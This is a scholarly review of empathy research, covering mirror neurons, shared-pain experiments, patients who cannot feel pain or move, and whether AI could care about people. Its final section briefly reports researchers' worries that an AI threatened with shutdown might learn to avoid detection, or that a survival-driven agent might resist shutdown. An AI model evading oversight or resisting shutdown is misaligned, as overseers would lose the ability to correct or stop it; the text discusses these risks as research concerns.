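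In *Artificial Companions* (2010), the Belgian philosopher of technology Mark Coeckelbergh argues that a robot can become a companion only if people can empathise with it, which requires it to mirror human vulnerability. He calls this "vulnerability mirroring". One objection is that a robot that only seems fragile deceives its owner. Coeckelbergh has some sympathy with this objection but thinks it needs a better defence, because appearances also matter a great deal between human beings. His argument is about human empathy for robots and does not show that a fragile robot would care about people. Someone may sympathise with a robot that whimpers when dropped even if the robot feels no sympathy for them.

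The philosopher Paul Dumouchel and the philosopher of science Luisa Damiano take a middle position on such robots. According to Tumminelli's *Human Empathy in the Face of Affective Robotics* (2025), they distinguish robots that only display emotion, to draw a reaction from people, from robots whose designers also try to model the internal regulation of emotion. They hold that the exchange between a person and a robot differs in kind from human empathy but can encourage empathy in the person. Tumminelli takes a stricter view, drawing on Edith Stein, a German phenomenologist who in 1917 described empathy as a process that starts with seeing another's living, expressive body. The observer enters into the other's experience and then steps back, recognising it as someone else's. Tumminelli concludes that human empathy can only occur between two living bodies, so a robot can neither empathise in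 this way nor be the object of such empathy.

Cheng and Zhang (2025), in *The Mechanism of Responsibility Generation and the Logic of Ethical Governance*, apply phenomenology to robots that already work among people. They describe three stages. A person first perceives the robot as a bodily presence, perhaps stepping aside for it without thinking. The robot then becomes part of a shared situation, and finally seems to call for an ethical response. Cheng and Zhang place the resulting responsibility entirely with humans. They cite an experiment in which people blamed robots when joint tasks failed, and warn that such blame lets designers and manufacturers off too lightly.

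They are equally firm that present AI cannot hear the call. They cite recent tests in which people rated the moral answers of language models above human ones, and reply that a system can produce such answers without compassion or conscience. Their main reason comes from Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, who held that consciousness gives meaning to what it is directed at. They argue that only a conscious being can grasp what its actions mean. Vulnerability plays no part in this argument, so a conscious machine might qualify even if nothing could harm it. Being easy to break would not qualify a robot that was aware of nothing.

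## Does empathy need the observer's own body to copy what it sees?

Levinas thought that another person's suffering affects us much as touch does, before we have formed any view about it. Theorists of embodied simulation believe they have found a mechanism that could work this way. They think that when a nurse sees a cook snatch his hand off a hot pan, she understands him partly through the brain areas she uses to move her own hand and feel pain in it. If nothing else can provide this understanding, a being without a body that can move and feel pain cannot understand part of what people go through.

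### What the monkeys' neurons did

In the early 1990s, Giacomo Rizzolatti and his group at the University of Parma recorded from single neurons in a part of the macaque brain that helps plan hand movements. Some of the neurons that fired when a monkey picked up a piece of food also fired when it sat still and watched an experimenter pick one up. In 1996 the group reported that 92 of the 532 neurons did this, and called them mirror neurons. These cells generally did not respond to food on its own or to a hand miming a grasp without an object. In about a third of them, the seen and performed actions that made the cell fire matched closely, down to the type of grip. The match was looser in most of the others.

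Maria Alessandra Umiltà and her colleagues (2001) then hid the end of the movement behind a screen. About half of the mirror neurons they tested still fired when the hand reached behind the screen to where the monkey had seen food, but not when the monkey had seen that nothing was there. So the firing depends partly on what the monkey expects the hand to do.

Researchers can seldom record from single cells in people. In 2010, Roy Mukamel and his colleagues did so in 21 epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons, and found cells that responded both when a patient performed an action and when the patient watched someone else perform it. Most human studies use indirect measures of motor resonance, which is activity in an observer's movement system that matches the action they are watching. For example, a magnetic pulse to the motor cortex makes a finger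 muscle twitch more strongly if the person is watching someone else use the same muscle. The mu rhythm, an electrical rhythm over the same part of the brain, weakens both when people move and when they watch others move.

### From matched actions to matched feelings

In "The 'Shared Manifold' Hypothesis" (2001), Vittorio Gallese, a member of the Parma group, proposed that the brain matches other people's sensations and emotions, as well as their grasps, to our own, so that we share a space of states with them. He called this space the shared manifold and described it at three levels. In the brain, the same circuits respond to oneself and to others. Functionally, the observer models other people as if she were in their position. In experience, she meets them as beings like herself.

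The monkey recordings provide data only on the first of these levels, and only for actions; the rest is theory. A cell that fires when the monkey sees a grasp shows that its brain links seeing the action with doing it. This doesn't show that the monkey uses the cell to understand the grasp, and it gives no evidence about whether the monkey shares another animal's feelings.

Some neurons seem to respond both when a person receives a painful stimulus and when someone else does. *The empathic brain and its dysfunction in psychiatric populations* describes recordings of such neurons in neurological patients, in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region deep in the middle of the brain. In 2019 Maria Carrillo and her colleagues found similar neurons in the same region in rats. When they temporarily silenced the region with a drug, rats froze less while another rat was getting shocks. This is good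 evidence that the region helps one rat catch another's fear, although a rat can be frightened without being concerned for the other.

Reviewers sometimes use the term "mirror system" much more broadly. In *Research progress on the mechanisms of pain empathy*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe a "core" mirror system for movement and an "extended" one that includes the cingulate cortex, the amygdala, the prefrontal cortex and the insula, a fold of cortex involved in sensing the body. They acknowledge that some of these regions may contain no mirror neurons. Activity in such a large network is therefore weak evidence of mirroring.

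Some philosophers doubt that we usually need to copy what we see in others to empathise with them. *A Life Form is a Lived Body* (Cianferoni, 2019) follows the German psychiatrist and philosopher Thomas Fuchs, who thinks that in everyday life we see people's feelings in their expressions and behaviour, and imagine or infer them only when something puzzles us. Fuchs still thinks the observer's body plays a large part, because two people who meet continually affect each other's posture, movement and feeling.

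### Do we understand actions by copying them?

The neuroscientist Gregory Hickok set out the best-known objections in "Eight Problems for the Mirror Neuron Theory of Action Understanding" (2009). Nobody had shown that a monkey with damage to these areas stops understanding what others do. Some patients who lose the ability to perform an action after a stroke can still recognise it, and we all understand actions we could never perform, such as a bird taking off. Hickok suggests that mirror neurons help an animal choose its next movement, since others' actions are often a cue for how to act.

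The psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Caroline Catmur propose that mirror neurons come to match seen actions with performed ones through associative learning. A baby watches her own hand as she grasps things, and adults imitate her. She therefore often sees an action while her brain is sending the command to perform it, and eventually the sight alone activates the command. If they are right, people need not be born with a mirror system, and it need not have evolved for the sake of empathy.

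In 2007, Catmur, Walsh and Heyes tested whether training could change this mirroring. Normally, watching someone move an index finger makes the observer's own index-finger muscle more responsive to a magnetic pulse. The researchers trained people to move their little finger whenever they saw an index finger move, and the other way round. Afterwards, the sight of a moving index finger had more effect on the little-finger muscle. It is hard to explain how a short period of training could reverse the mirroring if the matches between seen and performed movements are fixed from birth.

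A defender can reply that a learned mechanism may still be essential to understanding. Reading is learned, and people understand a great deal through it. Rizzolatti and the philosopher Corrado Sinigaglia also accept that we can recognise actions in other ways, but think the motor system gives us a special understanding of an action as something we could do ourselves. This answers the bird example, but it also weakens the theory, because an observer without this special understanding could still know what the other person was doing and why.

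Experiments that disturb the motor system provide a more direct test. John Michael and his colleagues (2014) used magnetic stimulation to disrupt the hand or lip area of people's premotor cortex, then showed them mimed actions. Disrupting the hand area made people less accurate at recognising hand actions, and disrupting the lip area did the same for mouth actions. The motor system therefore does contribute to recognising actions, so Hickok's objection fails in its most sweeping form. But Heyes and Catmur reviewed a decade of such work in 2022 and concluded that mirror-neuron areas help with low-level tasks, such as telling one grip from another, and not with working out people's intentions. The nurse's motor system may help her see that the cook is pulling his hand away, but she probably needs other processes to realise that he is hiding the burn from his boss.

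### Do people who mirror more feel more?

If motor resonance produces empathy, people with stronger motor resonance should be more empathic. Soukayna Bekkali and her colleagues pooled 52 studies with 1,044 participants in *Is the Putative Mirror Neuron System Associated with Empathy?* (2021). They found moderate correlations between activity in brain areas thought to contain mirror neurons and both emotional and cognitive empathy, but the results varied with the measurement method. They called the evidence preliminary.

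A correlation like this could arise without any copying. Empathic people may watch others more closely, and closer attention also changes the brain's responses. This is a particular problem with the mu rhythm, which is hard to separate from a neighbouring rhythm that varies with attention.

Autism was once the leading clinical example, because some researchers attributed autistic people's social difficulties to a "broken mirror", but the evidence has gone against them. *The Neural Underpinnings of Vicarious Experience*, a collection edited by Fitzgibbon, Ward and Enticott (2014), includes one experiment reported as evidence against a general mirror-system deficit in autism. Heyes and Catmur's later review found no good support for the idea.

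### Is seen pain the same as felt pain?

*Empathy for pain involves the affective but not sensory components of pain* (Singer et al., 2004) is the classic study of shared pain. The researchers scanned the brains of 16 women while each woman's partner sat beside the scanner. Sometimes the woman received a painful stimulus, and sometimes a signal indicated that her partner was receiving one. The anterior (front) part of the insula and part of the anterior cingulate cortex were active in both cases. Areas that register where a pain is and what it feels like were active only when the woman herself was hurt. Women who scored higher on empathy questionnaires showed more activity in the shared regions, though a correlation in 16 people is very imprecise. The researchers concluded that we share the unpleasantness of another's pain but not the sensation.

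However, two experiences can activate the same brain region without having much in common. To compare them more closely, researchers look at the pattern of activity across voxels, the many small volumes that make up a brain scan. Corradi Dell’Acqua, Hofstetter and Vuilleumier (2011), in *Felt and Seen Pain Evoke the Same Local Patterns of Cortical Activity*, did this with 28 women and found that felt and seen pain produced similar patterns in the anterior insula. But unpleasant pictures that showed no pain produced a similar pattern there too, so the insula may have been responding to something unpleasant, whether or not it was painful.

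The insula might even respond to anything that stands out. *Nociceptive Local Field Potentials Recorded from the Human Insula Are Not Specific* (Liberati, Klöcker and colleagues, 2016) reports direct recordings from 47 sites in people's insulas. Painful stimuli produced responses, but harmless vibrations, sounds and sights also did so in the same places. However, *Intracranial human recordings reveal association between neural activity and perceived intensity* describes seven epilepsy patients who watched clips of a woman in pain. Activity in the insula rose and fell with how much pain they thought she was in. The insula evidently carries information about other people's pain, but it could do so without reusing the processes behind the patients' own pain.

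The strongest evidence against shared pain comes from Krishnan, Woo and colleagues (2016), in *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns*. They applied heat of 46, 47 or 48°C to the forearms and feet of 28 people, and also showed them pictures of injured hands and feet. The participants had to imagine that the injuries were happening to their own bodies. The researchers then used a "signature" of felt pain that earlier studies had established. It gives every voxel a weight, positive or negative, and the score for a scan is

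score = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ,

where *a* is the activity in a voxel and *w* is its weight. A higher score should mean more pain.

The score was higher for the most painful heat than for the least painful in every participant. But it was higher for pictures of worse injuries in only 32% of participants, where guessing would give about 50%. Krishnan and her colleagues then built a second signature from the pictures and tested it on people whose scans they hadn't used to build it. This signature distinguished the worst injuries from the mildest in every participant but did no better than chance with heat. The weights of the two signatures were almost completely unrelated, with a correlation of −0.03. Seeing pain relied mainly on brain regions that people use to think about what others think and want.

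In *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others*, Braboszcz, Brandao-Farinelli and Vuilleumier (2017) reply that the instruction to imagine the injury encouraged deliberate perspective-taking. They asked their own participants only to say whether a pictured hand was left or right, and did find overlapping patterns in the insula. Their point is reasonable, since a nurse who winces usually hasn't decided to imagine anything. But if deliberately picturing an injury to one's own foot doesn't produce the brain's pattern for pain, at least one kind of simulation works without copying pain.

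Riečanský and Lamm (2019), in *The Role of Sensorimotor Processes in Pain Empathy*, report that seeing an injury also strengthens the spinal reflex that pulls a limb away from harm, and that unpleasant pictures with no pain in them do the same. They interpret much of the bodily response to others' pain as defensive. When the nurse's hand tenses at the sight of the burn, her body may be preparing to avoid the pan. Riečanský and Lamm think this response can still help her understand the cook, because it puts her in a state more like his. Yet even people who have never felt ordinary pain show much of the same brain activity when they see others hurt, so such activity isn't proof that someone is reliving a pain of their own.

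### Changing the observer's own pain

Brain scans can show that two processes occur together, but not whether one causes the other. If responding to another person's pain depends on the processes behind feeling pain, then dulling someone's own pain should also dull their response to other people's. If the two merely happen in the same part of the brain, there is no reason to expect this.

Rütgen, Seidel and colleagues (2015), in *Placebo analgesia and its opioidergic regulation*, scanned 102 people to test whether reducing their own pain also reduced their empathy. Some took a pill with no drug in it that they believed was a strong painkiller. They felt less pain from electric shocks and reported less empathy for another person who seemed to be getting shocks. Activity in the anterior insula and the cingulate cortex fell in both cases. In a second experiment, with 50 people, half received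 naltrexone, which blocks the body's own opioids. It removed the placebo's effect on their own pain and on their empathy. A companion study, *Reduction of Empathy for Pain by Placebo Analgesia Suggests Functional Equivalence* (2015), produced similar results with electrical recordings from the scalp.

In a study by Braboszcz and her colleagues, an anaesthetist used hypnosis to suggest to 20 people that their right hand was numb, and 17 of them had usable scans. Under hypnosis, the participants tolerated heat about 1.3°C higher before calling it painful. Photographs of hands in painful surgical situations normally activated the insula, the amygdala and other pain-related areas, but this response disappeared under hypnosis. Rare, eye-catching pictures unrelated to pain still produced a strong response in the insula, so hypnosis had not simply made people less alert. The researchers have no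 ratings of how the participants felt about the injured hands, so the result concerns brain activity and may not extend to empathy itself.

These are better tests than any comparison of scans, but they share a weakness. Someone who believes that a pill has made shocks milder may also come to believe that shocks are mild for other people. The naltrexone result makes this less likely to be the whole explanation, because naltrexone acts on brain chemistry. Still, Rütgen and colleagues later reported (2021) that the placebo also reduced people's responses to unpleasant touch, whether they felt it themselves or saw someone else feel it, and that naltrexone did not undo this. Part of the placebo's effect therefore seems to apply to unpleasant experiences in general.

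Later results have been mixed. *Placebo Analgesia Reduces Costly Prosocial Helping to Lower Another Person's Pain* (Hartmann, Forbes and colleagues, 2022) compared 45 people who took a placebo painkiller with 45 who did not. The study was preregistered, meaning its predictions and methods were published before data collection. The placebo reduced people's own pain but had no significant effect on how much pain they thought the other person felt or how unpleasant they found it to watch. The differences were between 0.04 and 0.15 standard deviations, whereas a very similar earlier study found differences between 0.44 and 0.76. An earlier paper from the same team, *Another's pain in my brain* (2021), found no evidence that a placebo treatment on a single part of the body changed the sensory side of empathy for pain.

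To get rid of expectations, Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm (2026), in *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain*, gave 35 people naltrexone on one day and a placebo on another, and told them that both were contrast agents for the scanner. The researchers predicted that blocking the body's natural painkillers would make people more sensitive to pain and more empathic. Instead, on naltrexone, people rated their own shocks as less painful (by 0.43 standard deviations) and found it less unpleasant to watch someone else get shocks (by 0.36). Their estimates of the other person's pain did not change significantly.

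The drug worked in the opposite direction to the one the theory predicts, which is a problem for the theory, and the effects were about as small as a study of this size could detect. Yet felt pain and the unpleasantness of seeing pain fell together, as they had in 2015. Braunstein and her colleagues note that all the placebo studies in this line come from their own laboratory in Vienna and still need independent replication. Researchers elsewhere have reported that acetaminophen (paracetamol), a painkiller that does not act on opioid receptors, also reduces empathy for pain.

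The way we process our own pain probably contributes to affective empathy, especially to how unpleasant it is to watch another person suffer. There is much less evidence that the observer reproduces the sensation of pain, or that affective empathy would be impossible without our own pain processing.

### Does concern depend on copying?

None of the ratings in these experiments measured empathic concern. The question "How unpleasant did it feel when the other person was stimulated?" comes closer to measuring personal distress.

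Hartmann and colleagues measured helping. In each of 75 trials, a participant could rest while a partner in another room received six shocks, or squeeze a handle hard to spare the partner one to five of them. (The partner was an actor and received none.) People who had taken the placebo helped less often than the others when their effort would spare only one shock, but just as often when it would spare more. When they did help, they squeezed very slightly less hard. People whose own pain was dulled were therefore still willing to work to prevent someone else's.

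The sensory cortex may help people judge how much help someone needs. Selene Gallo and her colleagues (2018) let participants give up money to reduce the pain of someone whose hand was being slapped. When they disrupted the part of the cortex that registers touch on the hand, donations followed the victim's pain less closely. This is some of the best evidence that bodily processes affect helping. But the study shows an effect on how well people match their help to the victim's pain, and someone could do that badly while caring a great deal.

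Yoni Ashar and his colleagues (2017) looked for concern more directly. They scanned 66 people listening to true stories about others' misfortunes, then asked when they had felt tenderness and when distress. Distress correlated with activity in premotor and sensory areas, where one would expect mirroring, while tenderness correlated with activity in regions involved in reward and valuation. Singer now draws a similar distinction. In an interview with the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, she associates empathy with negative emotions and compassion with positive ones. In a 2014 training study by Singer, Olga Klimecki and others, practice in sharing people's suffering made participants feel worse, and later practice in compassion raised their positive feelings again without making them indifferent.

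So concern has the weakest link to copying. A shared feeling may draw attention to someone who needs help and may sometimes prompt concern, but concern seems to rely largely on other processes. Both the nurse and the cook may be better off because the nurse no longer feels anything in her own palm.

### What a machine would have to copy

Matching another's state to one's own is a computation in which a system detects signs of the other's state and activates the internal state it uses for itself. None of these experiments shows that only living tissue can do this. On Heyes and Catmur's account, a robot could learn to match actions by watching its own arm move, as a baby watches her hand. Engineers could also have it use the same internal signal for damage to its own arm and to somebody else's.

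A language model has no body with which to copy a burned cook's pain, so it has to work out what the cook feels in some other way. Krishnan's participants seem to have done much the same when they looked at pictures of injuries, since the brain regions that tracked how bad an injury looked were mostly those used for thinking about other minds.

A robot with the right matching signals might still feel nothing, in which case it would lack affective empathy. We can't learn from the placebo and hypnosis experiments what a machine would need in order to feel, because all the participants were living people who could already be hurt.

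## Do people who feel no pain or cannot move still care about others?

Placebo pills and hypnosis briefly dull pain in people who know what it feels like. A few people have never felt pain, and others have lost feeling in much of their body or cannot move it. If caring about others requires pain, bodily sensation or movement, these people should care less than most of us do. The conditions take away different things, so each lets us test a different version of the claim.

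| Condition | What is missing | What usually remains |
|---|---|---|
| Congenital insensitivity to pain | Pain from injury and illness | Touch, movement, emotions |
| The same, with inability to sweat | Pain, temperature and much of the sense of the body's interior | Touch, sense of position, movement |
| Spinal cord injury | Some or all feeling and movement below the injury | Feeling and movement above it, and often chronic pain |
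| Möbius syndrome | Facial movement, from birth | Movement and feeling in the rest of the body |
| Locked-in syndrome | Almost all movement except of the eyes | Bodily sensation |
| Primary autonomic failure | Many automatic responses, such as adjusting blood pressure | Touch and voluntary movement |
| Alexithymia | The ability to identify and describe one's own feelings | Sensation and movement |

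### People who have never felt pain

People with congenital insensitivity to pain are easily injured. The Scientist's *Life without Pain* describes a boy who bit off part of his tongue without complaint and whose fractured skull nobody noticed until doctors took X-rays. Gerrans (2024), in *Pain suffering and the self*, cites a woman who often smelled her burning flesh before she realised she had injured herself. These people lack the experience that supposedly teaches others what an injury means.

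In *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006), the French neurologist Nicolas Danziger and his colleagues tested how well patients who feel no pain judge pain in others. When the patients heard descriptions of painful situations, they rated the pain much as other people did. They were also about as likely to see pain in facial expressions. But when they watched video clips of painful events in which nobody cried out or visibly reacted, they rated the injuries as less painful than other people did, varied more in their ratings, and found the clips less upsetting.

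A nurse with this condition would probably judge the cook's burn accurately if he told her about it or grimaced, but she might underestimate it if she only saw his palm touch the pan. The epistemic reading of the argument, that only a being that can be hurt knows what harm is, predicts this mistake but not how much the patients got right.

Patients who were more emotionally empathic, meaning more easily moved by other people's feelings, also saw more pain, both in faces and in the silent clips. The controls showed no such link. Danziger's explanation is that most people can judge an injury from their own experience of pain, even if they are not especially empathic. The patients have no such experience, so they may miss how bad an injury is unless other people's distress easily moves them. The controls' ratings of the clips also varied less, which made any link with empathy harder to detect,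 but this would not explain the result with faces.

Danziger, Isabelle Faillenot and Roland Peyron then scanned the brains of 13 patients and 13 controls (Jarrett, *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain*, 2009). The participants saw photographs of body parts in painful situations (Inserm, *Peut-on partager une douleur que l'on n'a jamais éprouvée ?*, 2009) and faces in pain. The researchers predicted that the patients would show less activity in the anterior insula and part of the cingulate cortex, the regions that other studies had linked to shared pain (quoted in *The Neurobiology of Empathy through Pain Research*, 2009). But both regions responded in the patients too.

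In the controls, however, stronger activity in these regions went with stronger physical arousal, but in the patients it did not. Only the patients' empathy scores rose with activity in regions along the brain's midline that people use to take another's perspective. Danziger's team suggested that the insula and cingulate register how upsetting a sight is, and that the patients made up for their lack of pain by imagining the other person's feelings. The patients might have drawn on grief or rejection, which also engage the insula and cingulate.

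Braboszcz and colleagues mention other possibilities, including that a brain that develops without pain organises itself differently. A defender of embodied simulation could accept this and say that the patients' empathy works in an unusual way, but that would still mean pain is not necessary for empathy.

Gerrans describes similar results from people born without a limb. When they see an injury to a body part they don't have, their anterior insula still responds, and they seem to infer what the other person feels.

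None of this research measured whether the patients wanted to help anyone, so it bears on cognitive and affective empathy more than on concern. The best hint about concern comes from one patient with congenital insensitivity to pain, whose only experience of pain was a headache. *tension type headache as unique pain* (2009) connects the headache with losing a loved one. Such grief suggests that the patient cared about the person they lost.

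### Losing feeling below an injury

Galli, Sebastianelli and colleagues (2025), in *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury*, compared 15 people with spinal cord injuries to 15 healthy controls. The patients had complete injuries at chest level, so they had lost feeling and movement in the lower body but could use and feel their hands normally. All of them also had chronic pain.

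The patients averaged 55.06 on a standard empathy questionnaire, compared with 67.6 for the controls. They reported less perspective-taking and less empathic concern (16.73 against 20.4), but about as much personal distress. Both groups also sorted photographs of a hand touched by a needle or a cotton bud into painful and not painful. Both made very few mistakes, but the patients took about 940 milliseconds to classify the needle pictures and the controls about 790. Galli and colleagues interpret the delay as a weaker response to another's pain. That is possible, but pressing a button more slowly doesn't show that the patients were indifferent.

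Patients whose chronic pain had been more unpleasant over the previous eight months tended to report less concern for others (*r* = −0.62). With so few patients, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.16 and −0.86. The researchers also checked many correlations, which makes it more likely that one would look strong by chance. Unpleasantness in the last week showed no significant link with concern. If the main result is right, it counts against the idea that suffering makes a being kinder. Constant pain might leave a person with little attention for anyone else. Low mood could also explain the result by making pain feel worse and other people seem more distant, although the study excluded anyone with a diagnosed psychiatric disorder.

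Every patient had both a complete spinal cord injury and chronic pain, so the study cannot show whether they lost empathy because they lost feeling in their bodies or because they were in pain. Separating the two explanations would have required patients with the same injuries and no pain, and people with chronic pain and undamaged spinal cords.

*Cognitive and Emotional Empathy in Individuals with Spinal Cord Injury* (Guadagni, Sarà and colleagues, 2019) gives some reason to think the pain was responsible. The researchers compared 20 patients with 20 controls and expected the patients to be less empathic. Eighteen of the patients had neck injuries, which affect more of the body than the injuries in Galli's study, although 13 of the 20 injuries were incomplete and may have left some sensation. The patients reported as much empathic concern as the controls and scored higher on perspective-taking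 (24.6 against 21.2). They also reacted about as strongly as the controls to pictures of people in happy, neutral and distressing scenes.

Guadagni and her colleagues conclude that patients rely on thinking about other people's feelings instead of simulating them. Their data don't fully support this, since the patients' emotional responses were normal and the perspective-taking score is based only on self-report. Two other findings fit the idea better. The patients were worse at recognising neutral scenes as neutral, and those injured longest ago responded less to happy pictures but no less to distressing ones. The study did not measure chronic pain, so it can't show whether these patients were more empathic than Galli's because they hurt less.

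Sensation may matter in a more limited way. *Topographic mapping of the sensorimotor qualities of empathic reactivity* (Scandola, Beccherle and colleagues, 2024) used virtual reality to show people with paraplegia a needle going into a hand or a foot. The participants could feel their own hands but not their own feet. Their frowning muscles reacted less than the controls' did when the needle went into the foot, but not when it went into the hand. Yet they described the pain in the same way as the controls, and their automatic bodily responses, such as sweating, were no weaker overall. This suggests that physically mirroring an injury depends partly on having feeling in the same body part, but judging the injury and being moved by it do not. The study also makes lost sensation a less likely explanation of Galli's results, because Galli's patients had normal feeling in their hands and saw only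 pictures of hands.

*Massive body-brain disconnection consequent to spinal cord injuries* (Moro, Beccherle and colleagues, 2023), a review of about 60 studies, describes the largest comparison, a 2017 survey of 110 patients and 80 controls by Hooshang Saberi and Mahsa Ghajarzadeh. The patients had more trouble understanding their own emotions and coping with stress, but reported as much empathy and social responsibility as the controls. A questionnaire can miss small changes, and people like to think of themselves as caring. Still, if concern for others depended on feeling most of one's body, a survey of this size should have found a difference.

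### Faces and bodies that cannot move

People with Möbius syndrome cannot smile or frown, because the nerves that control the face did not develop properly before birth. *Testing EEG functional connectivity between sensorimotor and face processing visual regions* connects the syndrome to the theory of embodied simulation. If that theory is right, someone who has never smiled should find it harder to recognise a smile.

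The evidence is mixed. *Children with facial paralysis due to Moebius syndrome exhibit reduced autonomic modulation* compared 13 children with the syndrome and 16 without it. While watching facial expressions, the children with the syndrome showed smaller automatic responses, measured from facial temperature and breathing's effect on the heartbeat. They were also slightly worse at recognising emotions. But in *Facial Mimicry Is Not Necessary to Recognize Emotion* (2010), the psychologists Kathleen Bogart, who has the syndrome, and David Matsumoto found that 37 adults with it recognised expressions about as well as 37 controls did.

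Even where people with the syndrome do worse, their inability to copy facial expressions may not be the reason. Many cannot move their eyes normally, and *First Report of Generalized Face Processing Difficulties in Möbius Sequence* describes trouble with faces that goes beyond reading emotions. *Autonomic Responses to Emotional Stimuli in Children Affected by Facial Palsy* adds that some have hearing loss and roughly one in ten has a mild intellectual disability.

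These studies test recognition and automatic responses, and provide very little evidence about concern. *Training in Compensatory Strategies Enhances Rapport* reports another comparison by Bogart and Matsumoto, in which people with Möbius syndrome were no more depressed or anxious than controls but had lower social competence. Much of their social difficulty arises because other people cannot see their feelings in their faces. A nurse with the syndrome might look unmoved by the cook's burn while feeling very sorry for him.

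Locked-in syndrome is a more extreme loss of movement. Damage to the front of the brainstem paralyses the whole body, and people with the syndrome can often communicate only with their eyes. They can still feel touch and pain. Moro and colleagues report a 2010 study by Francesca Pistoia and others in which locked-in patients had trouble recognising facial expressions but not emotional scenes. In Pistoia's later study, people with spinal injuries recognised facial expressions normally but did worse with scenes of fear and anger.

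This contrast gives the simulation theory some support, since people with spinal injuries can still move their faces. If Bogart and Matsumoto are right about Möbius syndrome, people who have never been able to move their faces may learn to read expressions in another way, but someone paralysed in middle age has not had time to do so. However, the damage in locked-in syndrome sometimes extends beyond the brainstem into regions that affect thinking, and Moro and colleagues call for more research.

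Their review reports no test of whether locked-in people are concerned for others. The French magazine editor Jean-Dominique Bauby expressed such concern in *The Diving Bell and the Butterfly* (1997), a memoir he dictated by blinking his left eyelid. He writes tenderly about his children and feels for his elderly father, who is too frail with age to leave his upstairs flat. Bauby had been able to move for more than forty years before he became locked in, so his book shows that concern for others can continue after a person loses movement, but not that it could develop in someone who had never moved.

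### Weak signals from inside the body

Perhaps caring depends less on pain or movement than on interoception, the sense of the body's internal state. One form of congenital insensitivity to pain comes close to testing this. Indo explains in *Nerve growth factor, interoception, and sympathetic neuron* that people with this form cannot sweat and lack the nerve fibres that carry pain, temperature and much other information about the body's interior. They also lack the nerves that produce the racing heart and goose bumps often felt with emotion. Their touch and movement are normal.

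Early clinical reports describe children with this condition as volatile and inclined to avoid relationships. The children lack interoception, but they also have intellectual disabilities and severe difficulty learning, and the same genetic fault probably destroys some neurons in the brain itself. Any of these could explain their behaviour, so the reports are not good evidence for the bodily view.

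Adults with primary autonomic failure lose many automatic bodily responses. Newton (2013) reports in *Walking a fine line* that they score lower on a questionnaire of emotional empathy than other people of the same age and sex. This is some of the better evidence that bodily feedback contributes to emotional empathy. But the patients still responded to others, and a serious illness can change a person's emotional life in other ways.

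Researchers usually measure interoception in healthy people by asking them to count their heartbeats without feeling for a pulse. Galli and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Delphine Grynberg and Olga Pollatos in which people who were better at sensing their own bodies felt more compassion for others in pain. In the same year, Vivien Ainley, Lara Maister and Manos Tsakiris found no link between heartbeat perception and scores on empathy questionnaires. People who are bad at counting heartbeats still have a great deal of bodily feeling, so these studies could not show that bodily feeling is necessary for caring about others.

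People with alexithymia find it hard to tell what they are feeling. Geoffrey Bird and his colleagues (2010) scanned autistic and non-autistic people while someone close to them received painful stimulation. Participants with more alexithymia had a weaker response in the insula, whether or not they were autistic. People with alexithymia also seem less concerned about others. In a 2013 experiment by Oriel FeldmanHall and her colleagues, people with more alexithymia gave up less money to spare someone electric shocks.

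These are some of the clearest signs of reduced concern in any of the conditions, and they occur in people who can feel pain and move normally. They support the first step of the argument from vulnerability, that caring involves certain feelings, because people who have trouble with their own feelings do less for others. They give little support to the second step, that only a being with a body that can be harmed has such feelings.

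### What the patients still have

When a child who never feels pain cares about others, her concern is evidence against the idea that children must feel pain and have it soothed to learn to care. But she still gets hungry, frightened and lonely, and her parents still feed and comfort her, which may be what matters on the developmental reading. She also learns about pain from them, by hearing what hurts and seeing them wince when she falls.

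The adults also have past experience to draw on. Danziger's patients could remember grief and rejection, and Galli's once had full feeling in their bodies. Gerrans points out that people with congenital insensitivity to pain have intact brain circuits for distress, even though injuries to their own bodies don't activate those circuits. They can therefore suffer, and caring about others may require being able to suffer in some way.

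These cases are strong evidence against the claim that caring requires physical pain, and fairly strong evidence against the claim that it requires movement or full bodily sensation. They don't rule out the broader claim that caring requires a vulnerable body, since every patient in these studies could fall ill and die.

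## Is an AI that reads feelings without sharing them like a psychopath?

People with psychopathy are almost the opposite of the patients who feel no pain. They feel pain from their own injuries, but many care little when others are hurt. Some are also good at reading people, which helps them charm and deceive. An AI system can likewise label a facial expression or reply kindly to a sad message, presumably without feeling anything. Newspapers have often called such systems psychopaths. Some researchers think the comparison points to a real danger and that artificial vulnerability is the remedy.

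### The argument for artificial vulnerability

Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing antisocial robots*, object that engineers mostly build the cognitive part of empathy, along with an outward show of sympathy. They see psychopathy as an example of the cognitive part working alone, since a person can understand a victim and still hurt him. They warn that a machine could do the same with much more power. To share people's feelings, they argue, it would need something like feelings of its own, which they trace to looking after a body that can be harmed. They therefore call for "artificially vulnerable, fully empathic AI".

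Their description of the field is roughly right. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* defines computational empathy as simulating empathic responses by recognising emotional states and responding to them. A system could do both without sharing any feeling. But the chapter also describes researchers who give agents bodies partly to study how empathy depends on having a body.

Damasio's group has since extended the comparison. Crable writes that human sociopaths at least fear consequences for themselves, whereas AI has no pain or fear of death to restrain it. In 2019, Damasio and Kingson Man outlined a remedy in which an AI would treat certain internal variables as its "health" and try to keep them balanced. Bad actions would upset the balance and good ones would restore it. However, a being that behaves well only to protect its balance resembles a sociopath who is afraid of prison. Crable also warns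 that threatening an AI with shutdown might teach it to avoid detection.

In their 2025 paper, Christov-Moore and colleagues derive care from mortality. A mortal agent has reason to keep many options open, and so to maintain what they call empowerment, its influence over its possible futures. Other agents can widen or narrow its options, so protecting those agents often benefits it in the long run. It may even come to treat reliable partners as part of itself.

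The first step explains cooperation, but a clever psychopath also looks after people who are useful to him. The second step comes closer to concern. But if an agent extends its sense of self to partners who are reliable and well coordinated with it, it is unlikely to include a cook with a badly burned hand, at least until he recovers. Christov-Moore and his co-authors acknowledge that an agent that wants to survive might resist shutdown, but they suspect that a powerful agent with no stake in the world would be even more dangerous.

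### What people with psychopathy lack

Researchers usually assess psychopathy with a 20-item checklist by the psychologist Robert Hare. Some items concern callousness, lack of remorse and manipulation, and others concern an impulsive, antisocial way of life. A trained assessor scores the items from an interview and the person's records, and a total of 30 or more out of 40 commonly counts as high.

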